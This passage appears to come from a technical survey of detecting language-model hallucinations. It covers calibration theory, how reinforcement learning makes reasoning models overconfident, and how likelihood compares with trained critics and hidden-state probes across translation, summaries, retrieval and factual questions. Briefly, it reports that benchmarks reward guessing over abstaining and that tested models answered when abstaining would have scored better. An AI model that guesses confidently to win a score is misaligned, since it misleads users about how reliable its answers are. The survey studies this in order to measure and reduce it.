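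Kalai and Vempala proved an earlier form of this result that did not include questions or "I don't know" answers. One of their examples is posts about who ate what for lunch, where and why. If half of these posts appear only once in the training data, a calibrated model would invent about half of the lunches it describes. The argument does not apply to arithmetic, which follows rules, or to publications, which most training sets mention several times. Models have often invented publications anyway, so the singleton rate can't be the only cause of errors.

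### Why the theorem does not promise a good filter

Rearranging the first bound gives err_iiv ≤ (err + |V|/|E| + δ)/2. A calibrated model that makes few errors must therefore be good at separating valid texts from wrong ones by their likelihood. This ability may not carry over to filtering the model's own output, because the theorem's test draws its errors uniformly, and most of them are texts the model would almost never write. A filter has to detect the errors the model does write, which tend to have a high probability.

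In an extreme example, there are 9,500 valid texts, all equally common in the training data, and a million wrong ones. A model gives a probability of 1/10,000 to each valid text and to each of 500 wrong ones, and zero to the rest. Used as a classifier, it accepts every valid text and only 500 of the million errors, so it is wrong on 0.025% of the test. It is also perfectly calibrated by Kalai and Vempala's definition, because the 10,000 texts it can produce have an average frequency of 1/10,000 in the training data. Yet 5% of its output is wrong, and likelihood does not help find that 5% because every text it produces has the same score.

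Birthdays are the opposite case. If the model gives Einstein's birthday a probability of 99% and each possible birthday of an unknown person 0.3%, a filter on the probability of the date, given the question, removes almost all the guesses. The theorem allows both outcomes, so a user can't infer from it whether a likelihood filter will work.

### Are the errors inevitable?

Kalai and colleagues argue that language models can avoid hallucination, though some writers have claimed they can't. They point out that a program with a database of answers and a calculator makes no errors if it replies "I don't know" to everything else. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* also rejects the claim, because models can abstain when they are uncertain.

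Such a program has a large δ because it says "I don't know" far more often than people do in its training text. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) write in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a later version of the work, that models trained to avoid hallucination should be poorly calibrated. They are referring only to calibration to text, and the same program could still attach a perfectly calibrated confidence to each answer it gives.

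In *Innovation*, Das and Srivastava (2026) use Kalai and Vempala's framework to prove that a model which gives some probability to statements outside its training data will, with high probability, produce errors, whether or not it is calibrated. More training data alone cannot eliminate the errors while the model keeps producing such statements. This is consistent with the advice to abstain, since a model that abstains makes fewer new statements.

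The proof assumes that true statements are rare and that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. That is reasonable for birthdays but not for arithmetic, where a model that has learned the rules can write correct sums it has never seen.

### Confidence in a meaning instead of a text

The birthday example works because there is only one way to write each date. For ordinary answers, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, a paper from Apple, add up the probability of every response with the same meaning:

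confidence = the largest value, over all answers a, of Σ P(response | question), summed over the responses that mean a

Nobody can list every possible response, so they estimated this by sampling 50 responses per question and grouping them by meaning. "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as the same answer, so different phrasings don't split its probability. The confidence is the share of responses in the largest group, and correctness is judged against the dataset's reference answer. Semantic entropy, a detector that uses the same kind of grouping, measures how spread out the responses are across all the groups.

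Nakkiran and colleagues use a property they call local loss optimality to explain how a model trained to predict tokens can be calibrated on meanings. Suppose that, on some set of questions, a model gives its top answer 70% of the probability, but that answer is right only 60% of the time. Scaling all the answer's phrasings down to a total of 60%, and everything else up to 40%, would reduce the average NLL of the reference answers by about 0.023 nats per question. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no adjustment of this kind can lower its loss.

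They prove the remaining steps only in part, and they assume that pretraining finds any improvement that is easy to learn. The model writes one token at a time, so it has to start making this adjustment at the first token. It must therefore be able to predict the distribution of its answers from the question alone, though it need not know which answer is right. That is plausible for a question about the capital of France, but less so for a problem that takes many steps to solve. The argument also covers only training that minimises NLL, so it does not apply to reinforcement learning.

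The researchers tested these predictions in more than 650 experiments. They used models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families, on two sets of mathematics problems and two sets of factual questions. They tested chain of thought, in which the model writes out its reasoning before the answer, only on the mathematics problems. Their plots of calibration error show the following pattern.

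| Model | Kind of answer | Calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Base | A word, phrase or sentence | Good in nearly every experiment, on all four datasets |
| Base | Chain of thought | Underconfident |
| Instruction-tuned | A word, phrase or sentence | Often poor, usually overconfident |
| Instruction-tuned | Chain of thought | Underconfident on grade-school problems, overconfident on harder ones |

Base models with fewer than a billion parameters were as well calibrated as large ones. They were less accurate, so they must have been less confident. A filter based on a small model could therefore reach the precision the user asks for, but it would keep few answers.

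Underconfidence lowers a filter's recall. On grade-school problems, the base models' most common answer after a chain of thought was almost always right, even when it made up well under 100% of the samples, so a high threshold would discard many correct answers. Overconfidence lowers precision because wrong answers pass a threshold that should have excluded them.

Instruction tuning does not always cause poor calibration. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral-7B: the base model, one fine-tuned on example responses, and one trained further with direct preference optimisation, which uses pairs of preferred and rejected responses. The first two, both trained to minimise negative log-likelihood (NLL), were better calibrated than the third.

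They also tested the condition about predicting answers. For five sizes of Qwen2.5 and all three kinds of answer, they trained a small add-on to predict the model's own distribution of answers to grade-school problems. Where the add-on did well, the model was usually well calibrated. The worst cases were chain-of-thought answers and the smallest model's answers in sentences.

These results have limits for filtering. Estimating each confidence takes dozens of samples. The experiments cover only the most common answer to each question, so a less common answer that makes up 20% of the samples may not be right 20% of the time. Nakkiran and colleagues expect their result to fail on TruthfulQA because its questions are about misconceptions common in training text.

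### What reinforcement learning changes

Most models people use have gone through reinforcement learning, which rewards good responses instead of fitting text. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's plots for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which show that the base model was well calibrated and that calibration was worse after reinforcement learning.

One reason may be how developers score their models. Kalai and colleagues point out that most benchmarks give no credit for "I don't know", so guessing always has a better expected score than abstaining. In their 2026 paper, they asked Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 to answer 4,326 factual questions and told them that abstaining would earn 75% credit. Under that rule, answering raises the expected score only if the answer is more than 75% likely to be right. All four models scored lower than they would have by always abstaining,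 so fewer than 75% of the answers they gave were right. Newer models may do better.

Reasoning models usually learn from verifiable rewards, in which an automatic check accepts or rejects the final answer. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B this way in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*. On AIME competition problems, its mean confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and the variance fell from 0.006 to about 0.001. Overconfidence, measured as ECE only where confidence exceeds accuracy, rose from 0.312 to 0.362.

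The increase in confidence is better evidence than its level. Ma and colleagues define confidence as the product of the token probabilities. For a 500-token solution, a product of 0.88 would require an average token probability of 0.9997, so the reported figures may be averages per token. A per-token average does not estimate the chance that a solution is right, so comparing it with accuracy would exaggerate overconfidence. The lower variance means that solutions differ less in confidence, but their order need not change, so a filter could still work with a new threshold.

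Ma and colleagues attribute the increase to the reward. A model can earn the maximum reward by putting all its probability on one correct solution, and it gains nothing by spreading its probability when it is unsure. On an unfamiliar problem, it can put just as much probability on a wrong solution. Their claim that every optimal model must concentrate its probability this way is too strong, since a model that divides its probability among several correct solutions earns the same reward.

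### Restoring calibration

To fix this, Ma and colleagues train the model to state a confidence after each solution, with separate rewards for the solution and the confidence. The confidence reward depends on whether that solution is correct and on how many of the model's attempts at the same problem succeed. On five mathematics benchmarks, the average ECE fell from 0.435 before training to 0.128 after, while accuracy improved as much as with ordinary reinforcement learning.

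The rewards for accuracy and calibration are kept separate because, in an overconfident model, changes that raise accuracy tend to raise confidence too. Two earlier methods that pursued both goals together improved calibration but produced models that were 3 to 4 points less accurate. However, *Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs* (2026) reports that joint training preserved both in two Qwen mathematics models, so the conflict may be avoidable.

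Other methods differ in where the confidence comes from. *RL-ARC* (2026) uses confidence that the model states in its reasoning and with its answer. It builds on the Brier score, the squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong), which is lowest on average when the confidence equals the true chance of being right. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) finds that models initially state a narrow range of confidences, so reinforcement learning has few others to try. Fine-tuning them first to use a wider range improved calibration and the ranking of right above wrong answers across 16 benchmarks. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) reads the confidence directly from the model instead of using a stated number, which makes the training signal less noisy.

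Most of these methods add a new confidence score and leave the text's likelihood unchanged. They also learn from answers that a judge has marked right or wrong, so they are more like a trained critic than a likelihood filter. Researchers tested them mainly on mathematics and code, where a program can check the answers, and good calibration there may not carry over to questions about facts.

### What a user can infer from a probability

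When a base model gives short factual answers, a user can treat the share of samples that agree on an answer as roughly the chance that it is right, provided the questions resemble the training text and don't involve popular misconceptions. The probability the model gives to a letter in a multiple-choice question can be interpreted the same way. But the likelihood of a single free-form statement isn't the chance that the statement is true, whichever model is used, because it also depends on how common the statement and its wording are.

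For chain-of-thought answers and models trained by reinforcement learning, the model's probability is only a score, and the user needs labelled answers to find out what accuracy it corresponds to. A few hundred are enough for a rough check. If 180 of 200 answers above a threshold are right, precision is 90% with a standard error of about two percentage points. The user can then replace the scores in each range with the accuracy observed there, which restores calibration for similar questions. This can't fix a poor ranking, because answers with similar scores will still be a mixture of right and wrong.

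## Does likelihood work better when there is a source text to check against?

A model that translates a sentence, summarises an article or answers from retrieved documents has the relevant facts in its input. In these tasks, an output is valid if the source supports it, whether or not it is true. The likelihood is the probability of the output given the source, so a low value may mean that the source doesn't support the output, not just that the wording is unusual.

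The log-likelihood splits into two parts:

log P(output | source) = log P(output) + log [P(output | source) / P(output)]

The first part, the log-probability without the source, reflects how common the output is anyway. The second part is how much the source raises that log-probability, and only this part concerns support. Suppose a rare technical sentence has a log-probability of −30 without the source, and a source that supports it adds 18, for a total of −12. A stock phrase with a log-probability of −10 scores higher even if the source adds nothing. A frequency correction would remove the first part, but most of the experiments below use the whole score.

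### Fact-checking by perplexity

Lee, Bang and colleagues (2020), in *Misinformation Has High Perplexity*, tested whether perplexity could identify false claims about COVID-19, which could not have appeared in GPT-2's training data. For each claim, they retrieved three sentences of evidence from scientific papers or material that fact-checking journalists had gathered. They trained GPT-2 further on all this evidence, without labels, and classified a claim as false if its perplexity was above a threshold. After this training, perplexity was 3.4 for "COVID-19 spreads from person to person" and 178 for "5G helps COVID-19 spread".

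The table compares this method with two trained classifiers given the same evidence. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for true and false claims. The first row is calculated from the number of claims in each class.

| Method | Scientific claims, accuracy | Macro-F1 | Political claims, accuracy | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answering "false" | 71.1% | 41.6 | 77.4% | 43.6 |
| Perplexity | 75.4% | 69.8 | 74.4% | 58.8 |
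| Classifier trained on Wikipedia claims | 64.8% | 58.1 | 46.6% | 37.9 |
| Classifier trained on political claims | 61.5% | 59.2 | 78.5% | 67.7 |

As with the commonsense critics, perplexity did better than the classifier only on material unlike the classifier's training data. The classifier trained on political claims needed only 500 labelled examples to score a higher macro-F1 than perplexity on such claims. Perplexity's accuracy is also unimpressive compared with the first row of the table, and the researchers reported results for the amount of training on the evidence that scored best.

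Lee and colleagues (2021) put the evidence before the claim in GPT-2's input, instead of training the model on it, and computed perplexity over the claim's tokens only. One of their test sets was 6,666 FEVER claims based on Wikipedia sentences, half of them supported. Using 50 labelled claims to choose the perplexity threshold, they got 73.7% accuracy with the largest GPT-2. The best of four classifiers trained on the same 50 claims reached 52.2%, barely above guessing. This is a weak test of trained critics, since 50 examples are far too few to train one (West and colleagues used 8,000).

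Without the evidence, accuracy on FEVER fell from 73.7% to 56.7%, so most of the signal there came from the source. Accuracy fell much less on scientific claims about COVID-19, from 78.2% to 73.4%, and on political ones, from 72.8% to 72.0%. GPT-2 was trained before the pandemic, so without evidence its scores must have depended mainly on the wording, and many of the myths are strange sentences. The paper's own examples have the same problem. Without any evidence, GPT-2 gave "All dogs speak English fluently" a perplexity of 328 and the true claim about hand-washing 97, but the sentence about dogs is also much odder.

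Likelihood also handled negation poorly. Lee and colleagues added a negated copy of each scientific claim, with the opposite label. The accuracy of the smallest GPT-2, with a threshold chosen from two examples, then fell from 66.8% to 53.0%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. An example in the 2020 paper suggests why. The best evidence against the claim that ibuprofen worsens COVID-19 symptoms was a sentence saying there was no evidence for it. That sentence repeats nearly all the claim's words, which makes the false claim easier to predict.

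### Translation, where likelihood does best

Translation models occasionally write a fluent sentence that has little to do with the source. For example, a model translated a German sentence about moving into a room and opening the windows to admire the view as "The staff were very friendly and helpful." Translation researchers call only this kind of error a hallucination, so a mistranslated name does not count.

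Guerreiro, Voita and Martins (2022), in *Looking for a Needle in a Haystack*, trained a standard German–English model with 77 million parameters and had it translate 1.3 million new sentences. They ran ten detection methods on the translations, sampled from those each method scored worst, and had professional translators judge the 3,415 sampled translations. About 60% of these were correct and 9% were hallucinations.

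Token-mean log-probability found more of the hallucinations than any other method that works without a human reference translation. COMET-QE, a trained critic that reads the source and the translation and predicts a human quality rating, found fewer than half as many, though it did well on milder errors. Guerreiro and colleagues suggest that such critics are trained on too few very bad translations to rate them properly.

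Likelihood clearly wins here, but only against one kind of critic. In *Detecting and Mitigating Hallucinations in Machine Translation*, Dale, Voita and colleagues (2022) tested other detectors on the same translations. Hallucinations are the positive class in the table, and flagging every translation would give about 9% precision for hallucinations of all kinds.

| Detector | What it was trained to do | AUROC, all hallucinations | Precision at 90% recall | AUROC, fully detached | Precision at 90% recall |
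|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token-mean log-probability | Translate | 83.0 | 13.9% | 93.5 | 31.0% |
| Source contribution | Translate | 84.9 | 12.5% | 98.7 | 67.4% |
| COMET-QE | Predict quality ratings | 70.2 | 14.2% | 66.1 | 6.0% |
| LaBSE | Match sentences with their translations | 91.7 | 25.9% | 98.5 | 70.3% |
| XNLI | Judge whether one sentence implies another | 90.9 | 24.1% | 98.7 | 60.4% |

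LaBSE and XNLI both beat likelihood, although neither was trained on hallucinations. A critic's success seems to depend on whether it has learned to compare the meanings of two texts. Likelihood beats COMET-QE, but it loses that advantage when a user wants to catch 90% of all hallucinations, because both methods then raise about six false alarms for each hallucination found. The data also exclude any hallucination that none of the ten original methods flagged, so every detector's recall may be lower in practice.

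Detachment probably lowers likelihood because a model that has stopped using the source has to predict each word from the English text alone. Many continuations are then plausible, and each gets only a small probability. Guerreiro and colleagues ran an experiment that fits this explanation. They took 200 translations flagged by likelihood and generated ten alternatives for each while randomly switching off parts of the network. The alternatives to hallucinations varied widely. When they used COMET-QE to pick the best alternative for each sentence, the share of correct translations rose from 33% to 85%. COMET-QE was therefore useful for comparing translations of the same sentence, but not for finding hallucinations among translations of different sentences. Likelihood, similarly, works better on matched pairs.

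A translation detached from its source can still have a high likelihood if it is a stock phrase. Dinh and Niehues (2025), in *Are Generative Models Underconfident?*, describe a small speech model that translated a Chinese sentence about trains and cars as "There we have it." After "There we", the model put most of its probability on "are", "have" and "go", which are common in English but irrelevant to the source.

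The source-contribution score in the table avoids this problem by estimating how much of each prediction comes from the source and how much from the words already written. At 90% recall, it had twice the precision of likelihood on fully detached translations, but it was no better than likelihood on hallucinations in general. In *Understanding and Detecting Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation via Model Introspection*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2023) built a detector on the same idea, which also beat quality-estimation critics on English–Chinese and German–English translations.

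### More languages and ordinary errors

Results from one language pair may not hold for others. In *HalOmi*, Dale, Voita and colleagues (2023) had professional translators judge 144 to 197 translations in each of 18 language directions, all from a 600-million-parameter Meta model. They scored detectors by how often they gave the worse of two translations the worse score, which equals AUROC when there are only two classes.

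Likelihood averaged 0.79 on hallucinations, compared with 0.78 for LaBSE, 0.75 for COMET-QE and 0.67 for XNLI. XNLI did well on major languages but dropped close to chance on Kashmiri, Manipuri and Yoruba, which were probably rare in its training data. Likelihood dropped less because the translation model had learned the languages it translates. But BLASER-QE, a newer critic built on a multilingual model of sentence meaning, matched the best detectors on major languages and beat them on the others. When omissions also counted as errors, BLASER-QE averaged 0.81, compared with 0.67 for likelihood.

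Likelihood is much worse at grading ordinary translations, where the model again splits probability among acceptable wordings. In an example from Dinh and Niehues, the model's leading continuations are a comma, "like" and "such as", all acceptable. Dinh and Niehues correct for this by giving each leading continuation the combined probability of all of them.

A translation model called DeltaLM scored other systems' English–German output. The correlation with human ratings averaged 0.07 for raw likelihood, 0.26 for the corrected score and 0.33 for a trained critic. Raw likelihood multiplies the probabilities of all tokens, so length probably explains part of its low correlation. In a test on single words, where length has no effect, the three correlations were much closer, at 0.14, 0.16 and 0.17.

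Likelihood is therefore a good way to detect rare, severe translation failures with little compute, especially in languages that no trained critic handles well. The evidence comes from small models built only to translate. Large general-purpose models now do much of the translation, and their hallucinations may be different.

### Summaries

Likelihood has a harder task here than in translation because a faithful summary can phrase the same facts in many ways. *TRUE* (2022) compares 12 automatic checks on 11 datasets in which people marked whether each text was consistent with its source. One check, BARTScore, is the likelihood that a separate model, BART, assigns to the text given the source. Another is an inference model with 11 billion parameters, trained to predict whether one text implies another. The table gives AUROC for both and for a simple count of the words the text shares with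 its source.

| Texts | Shared words | Likelihood | Inference model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/Daily Mail summaries | 63.8 | 80.9 | 82.1 |
| XSum summaries | 51.1 | 53.8 | 83.8 |
| Replies in a dialogue (BEGIN) | 86.4 | 86.3 | 82.6 |
| Reworded sentences (PAWS) | 51.1 | 77.5 | 86.4 |
| Claims about Wikipedia (FEVER) | 51.8 | 64.1 | 93.2 |
| Mean of nine datasets, without FEVER | 63.8 | 72.2 | 81.5 |

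Likelihood nearly matches the inference model on CNN/Daily Mail but is close to guessing on XSum. This is probably because CNN/Daily Mail summaries mostly copy phrases from the article, while an XSum summary condenses the article into a single new sentence. Copied text is highly probable, so an unsupported phrase stands out from it much more than it does among new phrases. BEGIN is the exception that favours likelihood, but counting shared words works just as well there.

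The inference model's size explains some of its lead. A much smaller version averaged 76.8, still 4.6 points ahead of likelihood. The three best checks were all based on inference or on generating and answering questions. Averaging their scores raised the mean to 86.0, so these checks make partly different mistakes.

Some of the remaining errors are mistakes in the human labels. *TRUE* examined 80 examples where all three of these checks disagreed with the human label and found that the label was wrong in 35, compared with 10 in a random sample of 100. The checks also did worse when the source was longer than about 200 tokens.

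### Answers from retrieved documents

RAGTruth is the standard test for answers based on retrieved text. *Leveraging Low-Level Symbolic Competences for Unsupervised Grounding in Hallucination Detection* (2026) describes it as covering question answering, news summaries, and descriptions of businesses written from structured data. People marked where each answer contradicts its source or adds something the source doesn't contain. The answers come from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama models, which are now old.

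Trained critics do well when there is a source text to check against. *SIRIN* (2026) reports that a judge fine-tuned from Qwen3-4B, a small open model, reached an AUROC of 91.8 to 93.5 on the three tasks. GPT-5.4-mini reached 82.0 to 88.8 without special training, and hidden-state probes also did worse than the fine-tuned judge. Likelihood has not shown comparable results. In *OpenHalDet*, perplexity was close to guessing on summaries.

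Training on inference appears to help here, as it did for West and colleagues' critic. In another *SIRIN* test, which seems to measure whether a passage can answer a given question, a model previously trained on inference scored 91.3, while a general text-reading model scored at chance.

These high scores call for some caution. *Sentence-Level Context Sensitivity as a Training-Free Detector of Unsupported Content* (2026) warns that answers to the same document share wording and evidence, so a critic trained on some of them can recognise others. It proposes a training-free alternative that removes pieces of the source and measures how each sentence's score changes, which comes close to isolating the second part of the formula at the start of this section.

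Critics' scores also vary widely. *RAGognizer* (2026) reports that the detector HDM-2-3B scored 88.0 on RAGTruth's questions and MiniCheck-7B only 63.1, but on another dataset MiniCheck scored 83.5 and HDM-2-3B 75.4. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) found that no detector, even a fine-tuned one, reached an F1 above 0.7 on errors that models had made naturally while answering from documents. On the paper's new benchmark, F1 was 0.09 to 0.23 lower for sources over 5,000 characters than for short ones. *SIRIN*'s judge had an F1 of 0.71 to 0.91 on RAGTruth, so the choice of model and training data must matter a good deal.

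A user who discards flagged answers also loses some good ones. The detector in *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), fine-tuned from Llama-2-13B, flagged 916 of RAGTruth's 2,700 test answers. Of these, 740 were labeled hallucinated and 176 clean in RAGTruth, a precision of 81%. *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) reports that RAGTruth's annotators missed many errors when marking faulty passages, so the true precision may be higher.

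### Which errors each signal catches

The translation studies sort errors by type most carefully, and likelihood and trained critics miss different ones.

| Error | Likelihood | Trained critics |
|---|---|---|
| Text unrelated to the source | Catches most | COMET-QE misses nearly all; LaBSE and XNLI do very well |
| Repeated words and phrases | Catches some | COMET-QE does better |
| Part of the source left out | Close to guessing | XNLI and LaBSE do somewhat better |
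| A wrong name | Weak | A critic trained on swapped words does better |

Likelihood detects omissions poorly because it scores only the words that are present, which may be perfectly translated even when a clause is missing. In *HalOmi*, likelihood scored 0.56 on omissions, LaBSE scored 0.64, and XNLI, which checks whether each text implies the other, scored 0.65. The best score, 0.77, came from measuring how much the model had used each word of the source.

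Likelihood also tends to miss additions that are true. One English sentence called Newt Gingrich a former US Speaker of the House, and the Spanish translation expanded this to "House of Representatives". Annotators marked the extra words as hallucinated, but the sentence had a mean log-probability of −0.39, better than many correct translations. LaBSE missed it too. By contrast, the correct translation of the one-word text "Kemet." as "Kemet." scored −2.76, because the text is short and the word is rare. For single words in the major languages, Dale and colleagues got a better signal by subtracting the log-probability each word has without the source, which helps correct for word frequency.

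Automatic checks in general have a similar difficulty with summaries. *BUMP* (2022), which pairs each correct summary with a copy containing one error, found that checks usually did worse on errors that distort information in the source than on errors that add new information. A distorted sentence keeps most of the source's vocabulary, so it still looks supported.

### Using a critic while the text is being written

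All the critics so far judge finished text. Lango and Dušek (2023), in *Critic-Driven Decoding for Mitigating Hallucinations in Data-to-text Generation*, use one at every step of generation instead. Their task is to turn a list of facts into sentences. The generator, BART, proposes its five most probable next tokens, and the critic estimates whether the text would still match the facts after each one. The program then picks the token with the highest score:

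score = log P(token | facts, text so far) + λ · log P(match | facts, text including the token)

The weight λ sets the critic's influence. Suppose BART gives an unsupported name a probability of 0.6 and the right name 0.3, while the critic gives the unsupported name a 0.01 chance of being a match and the right name 0.9. With λ = 0.25, the value the researchers used on their main dataset, WebNLG, the weighted products are 0.19 and 0.29, so the right name scores higher. If the critic had given the unsupported name 0.1, the products would be 0.34 and 0.29, and the unsupported name would still score higher.

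Training this critic requires no human judgements of generated text. The valid examples are the beginnings of the reference texts that BART was trained on. Lango and Dušek tried five ways of synthesizing the invalid ones. The simplest replaces the last word of a correct beginning with a random word from another text. Others insert whole sentences from elsewhere or use wrong continuations that a language model proposes.

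Five annotators then examined outputs for 100 WebNLG inputs. Major hallucinations (facts the data did not support) appeared in 40% of BART's ordinary outputs and in 29 to 30% with the three best critics. A difference of ten outputs in 100 could be due to chance, but on the full test set, significantly more outputs also passed an automatic inference check with the full-sentence critic (86.8%) than without it (84.1%).

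The two critics trained on errors from the fine-tuned BART itself helped least, leaving major hallucinations at 37%, possibly because BART's alternatives to the reference text are often correct and the critic learned to reject good wording. All five critics were at least 92% accurate on the kind of synthetic errors they were trained on, so this accuracy is a poor predictor of how much a critic will help. The results also varied with the material. On a set of dialogues, the simplest critic raised the inference check's score from 0.748 to 0.796, while three of the others lowered it.

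Steering can prevent an error, while a filter can only discard it after it has been generated. But steering requires access to the generator's token probabilities, and it slows generation because the critic runs at every step. It also cannot help when none of the generator's five proposals fits the facts.

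## Which signals detect wrong answers to factual questions?

When a model answers a question from memory, a filter has no source text to check the answer against. It can use the likelihood the model assigns to the answer, compare several answers to the same question, or use the model's internal activations. Classifiers trained on activations have the best results so far, but they often fail on new datasets. The evidence on likelihood is contradictory. On TruthfulQA, *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) found that Llama-3.3-70B's likelihood detected wrong answers no better than guessing, while Li and colleagues found that the same model's likelihood did clearly better. The most likely reason is that the model scored other people's answers in one study and its own in the other.

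### How each signal works

Mean log-probability is the token-mean NLL with its sign reversed, so it ranks answers exactly as perplexity does.

P(True), which Kadavath and colleagues introduced in 2022, is the probability that a model gives to "True" when asked whether a proposed answer is true. Prompts vary between studies. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) uses a prompt with examples that teach the model to give "True" a lower probability when its other answers to the same question vary in meaning. Li and colleagues give no examples and ask the model to end its reply with "Correct" or "Incorrect".

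SelfCheckGPT, which Manakul and colleagues published in 2023, has the model answer the question several more times and checks whether the new answers contradict the original. In one version, an inference model estimates the chance that each new answer contradicts each sentence of the original. With K new answers:

risk = the largest value, over all sentences s, of (1/K) · Σ P(new answer k contradicts s)

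Suppose a sentence in a biography gives a birth year, and the chance that a new answer contradicts it is 0.9 for four of five new answers and 0.05 for the fifth. The sentence scores the average, 0.73. The whole biography also scores 0.73 if no other sentence scores higher.

Semantic entropy, from Farquhar and colleagues (2024), puts two of the model's answers in the same group only if each implies the other. The spread across the groups is:

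H = −Σ p(group) · ln p(group)

If all five equally weighted answers are Paris, the entropy H is 0. If four are Paris and one is Lyon, H is 0.50, and if all five differ, H is 1.61. Neither this method nor SelfCheckGPT can detect an error that the model repeats in every answer.

Hidden-state probes use the lists of numbers that represent each token inside the model. In Llama-3.3-70B, each list has 8,192 numbers per layer. SAPLMA, which Azaria and Mitchell introduced in 2023, trains a small classifier on these numbers for statements that a judge has marked true or false. The simplest such classifier takes a weighted sum of the numbers, h, and converts it into a probability:

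P(wrong) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Training sets the weights w and the constant b. Like any trained critic, a probe needs labels, and it also needs an open model.

The signals differ greatly in cost. Li and colleagues timed them on Llama-3.2-3B, excluding the time to write the original answers.

| Signal | Extra generations per answer | Labels needed for training | Seconds per 100 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
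| Perplexity | 0 | No | 4.5 |
| SAPLMA | 0 | Yes | 4.6 |
| P(True) | 1 | No | 174 |
| SelfCheckGPT (inference version) | 5 | No | 441 |
| Semantic entropy | 5 | No | 444 |

P(True) was slow here partly because the model wrote an average of 68 tokens before finishing its verdict.

The original papers don't show which signal works best, because each used different questions and different models, all of which are now old. The SelfCheckGPT paper tested its method on biographies written by GPT-3. The SAPLMA paper used two small open models and simple statements about subjects such as cities and animals. Kadavath and colleagues used Anthropic models with up to about 52 billion parameters.

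### Wrong answers written to order

Later benchmarks gave researchers shared data, but many of the wrong answers in them were written deliberately. For many of the 35,000 examples in *HaluEval* (2023), ChatGPT wrote wrong answers on request and then picked the most plausible ones. *UHGEval* (2023) cites one instruction, to misunderstand the question's context and intention, and doubts that errors made this way resemble a model's natural ones.

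Hussain and Kantarcioglu show that wrong answers can be easy to detect without a language model. They compared the words of right and wrong answers using a standard measure of text similarity that gives rare words more weight. This score reached an AUROC of 0.98 on HaluEval.

Another problem is that in four of the six datasets, the prompt contained both the right answer and the wrong one, so a probe could pick up the text of the prompt instead of information stored in the model. The paper tested this with its own probe, DRIFT, which uses changes in activations between layers. DRIFT scored 0.96 on HaluEval in the usual format and 0.62 when the model wrote its own answers.

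A high similarity score shows that a dataset has a shortcut, but not that a particular detector uses it. The score can't serve as a practical detector itself because computing it requires the reference answer. The published formula also gives only one number for each pair of answers, and the paper does not explain how to get separate scores for the right and wrong answers from it.

### What PARALLAX found

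Hussain and Kantarcioglu ran 22 detection methods on Llama-3.3-70B. The table gives the AUROC for the main signals, plus text similarity for comparison. MedHallu contains medical questions, Legal contains questions about court cases, HaluBench mixes several fields, and RAGTruth contains answers based on retrieved documents.

| Signal | HaluEval | MedHallu | Legal | TruthfulQA | HaluBench | RAGTruth |
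|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean log-probability | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| P(True) | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.43 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Probe trained to predict semantic entropy | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| Classifier on log-probability patterns | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.52 |
| SAPLMA | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.48 | 0.75 | 0.91 | 0.46 |
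| DRIFT | 0.96 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.73 | 0.91 | 0.47 |
| Text similarity | 0.98 | 0.71 | 0.89 | 0.69 | 0.77 | – |

Mean log-probability is close to guessing on every dataset. The classifier on log-probability patterns, which is trained on labelled answers, does better than the mean on four datasets. It uses the minimum, variance, slope and entropy of the token log-probabilities as well as their mean. Averaging may therefore hide useful information, such as one very improbable name in an otherwise predictable sentence. But text similarity does better than the classifier on HaluEval and TruthfulQA and about as well on HaluBench, so the classifier may have learned the style of the wrong answers instead.

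Hussain and Kantarcioglu tested log-probability only on Llama-3.3-70B. On the other eleven models, they tested only SelfCheckGPT, SAPLMA, DRIFT and a simplified DRIFT, using TruthfulQA and HaluBench. Across all twelve models, SAPLMA averaged 0.71 on TruthfulQA and 0.88 on HaluBench, while SelfCheckGPT averaged 0.54 and 0.56. SAPLMA's TruthfulQA scores ranged from 0.63 for a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model to 0.87 for a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model.

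To test whether DRIFT learned something general, they trained it on each dataset in turn and tested it on all six.

| Trained on | HaluEval | MedHallu | TruthfulQA | Legal | RAGTruth | HaluBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.73 |
| MedHallu | 0.49 | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.33 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| Legal | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.35 |
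| RAGTruth | 0.45 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.31 |
| HaluBench | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.80 |

Most scores off the diagonal are near 0.5, so a probe trained on one dataset is usually useless on another. But in the last column, HaluBench, the probes trained on MedHallu, Legal and RAGTruth, which failed even on their own datasets, score 0.31 to 0.35, well below guessing. Right and wrong answers in HaluBench may differ in some strong, simple way, such as length, that almost any probe's output correlates with, positively or negatively.

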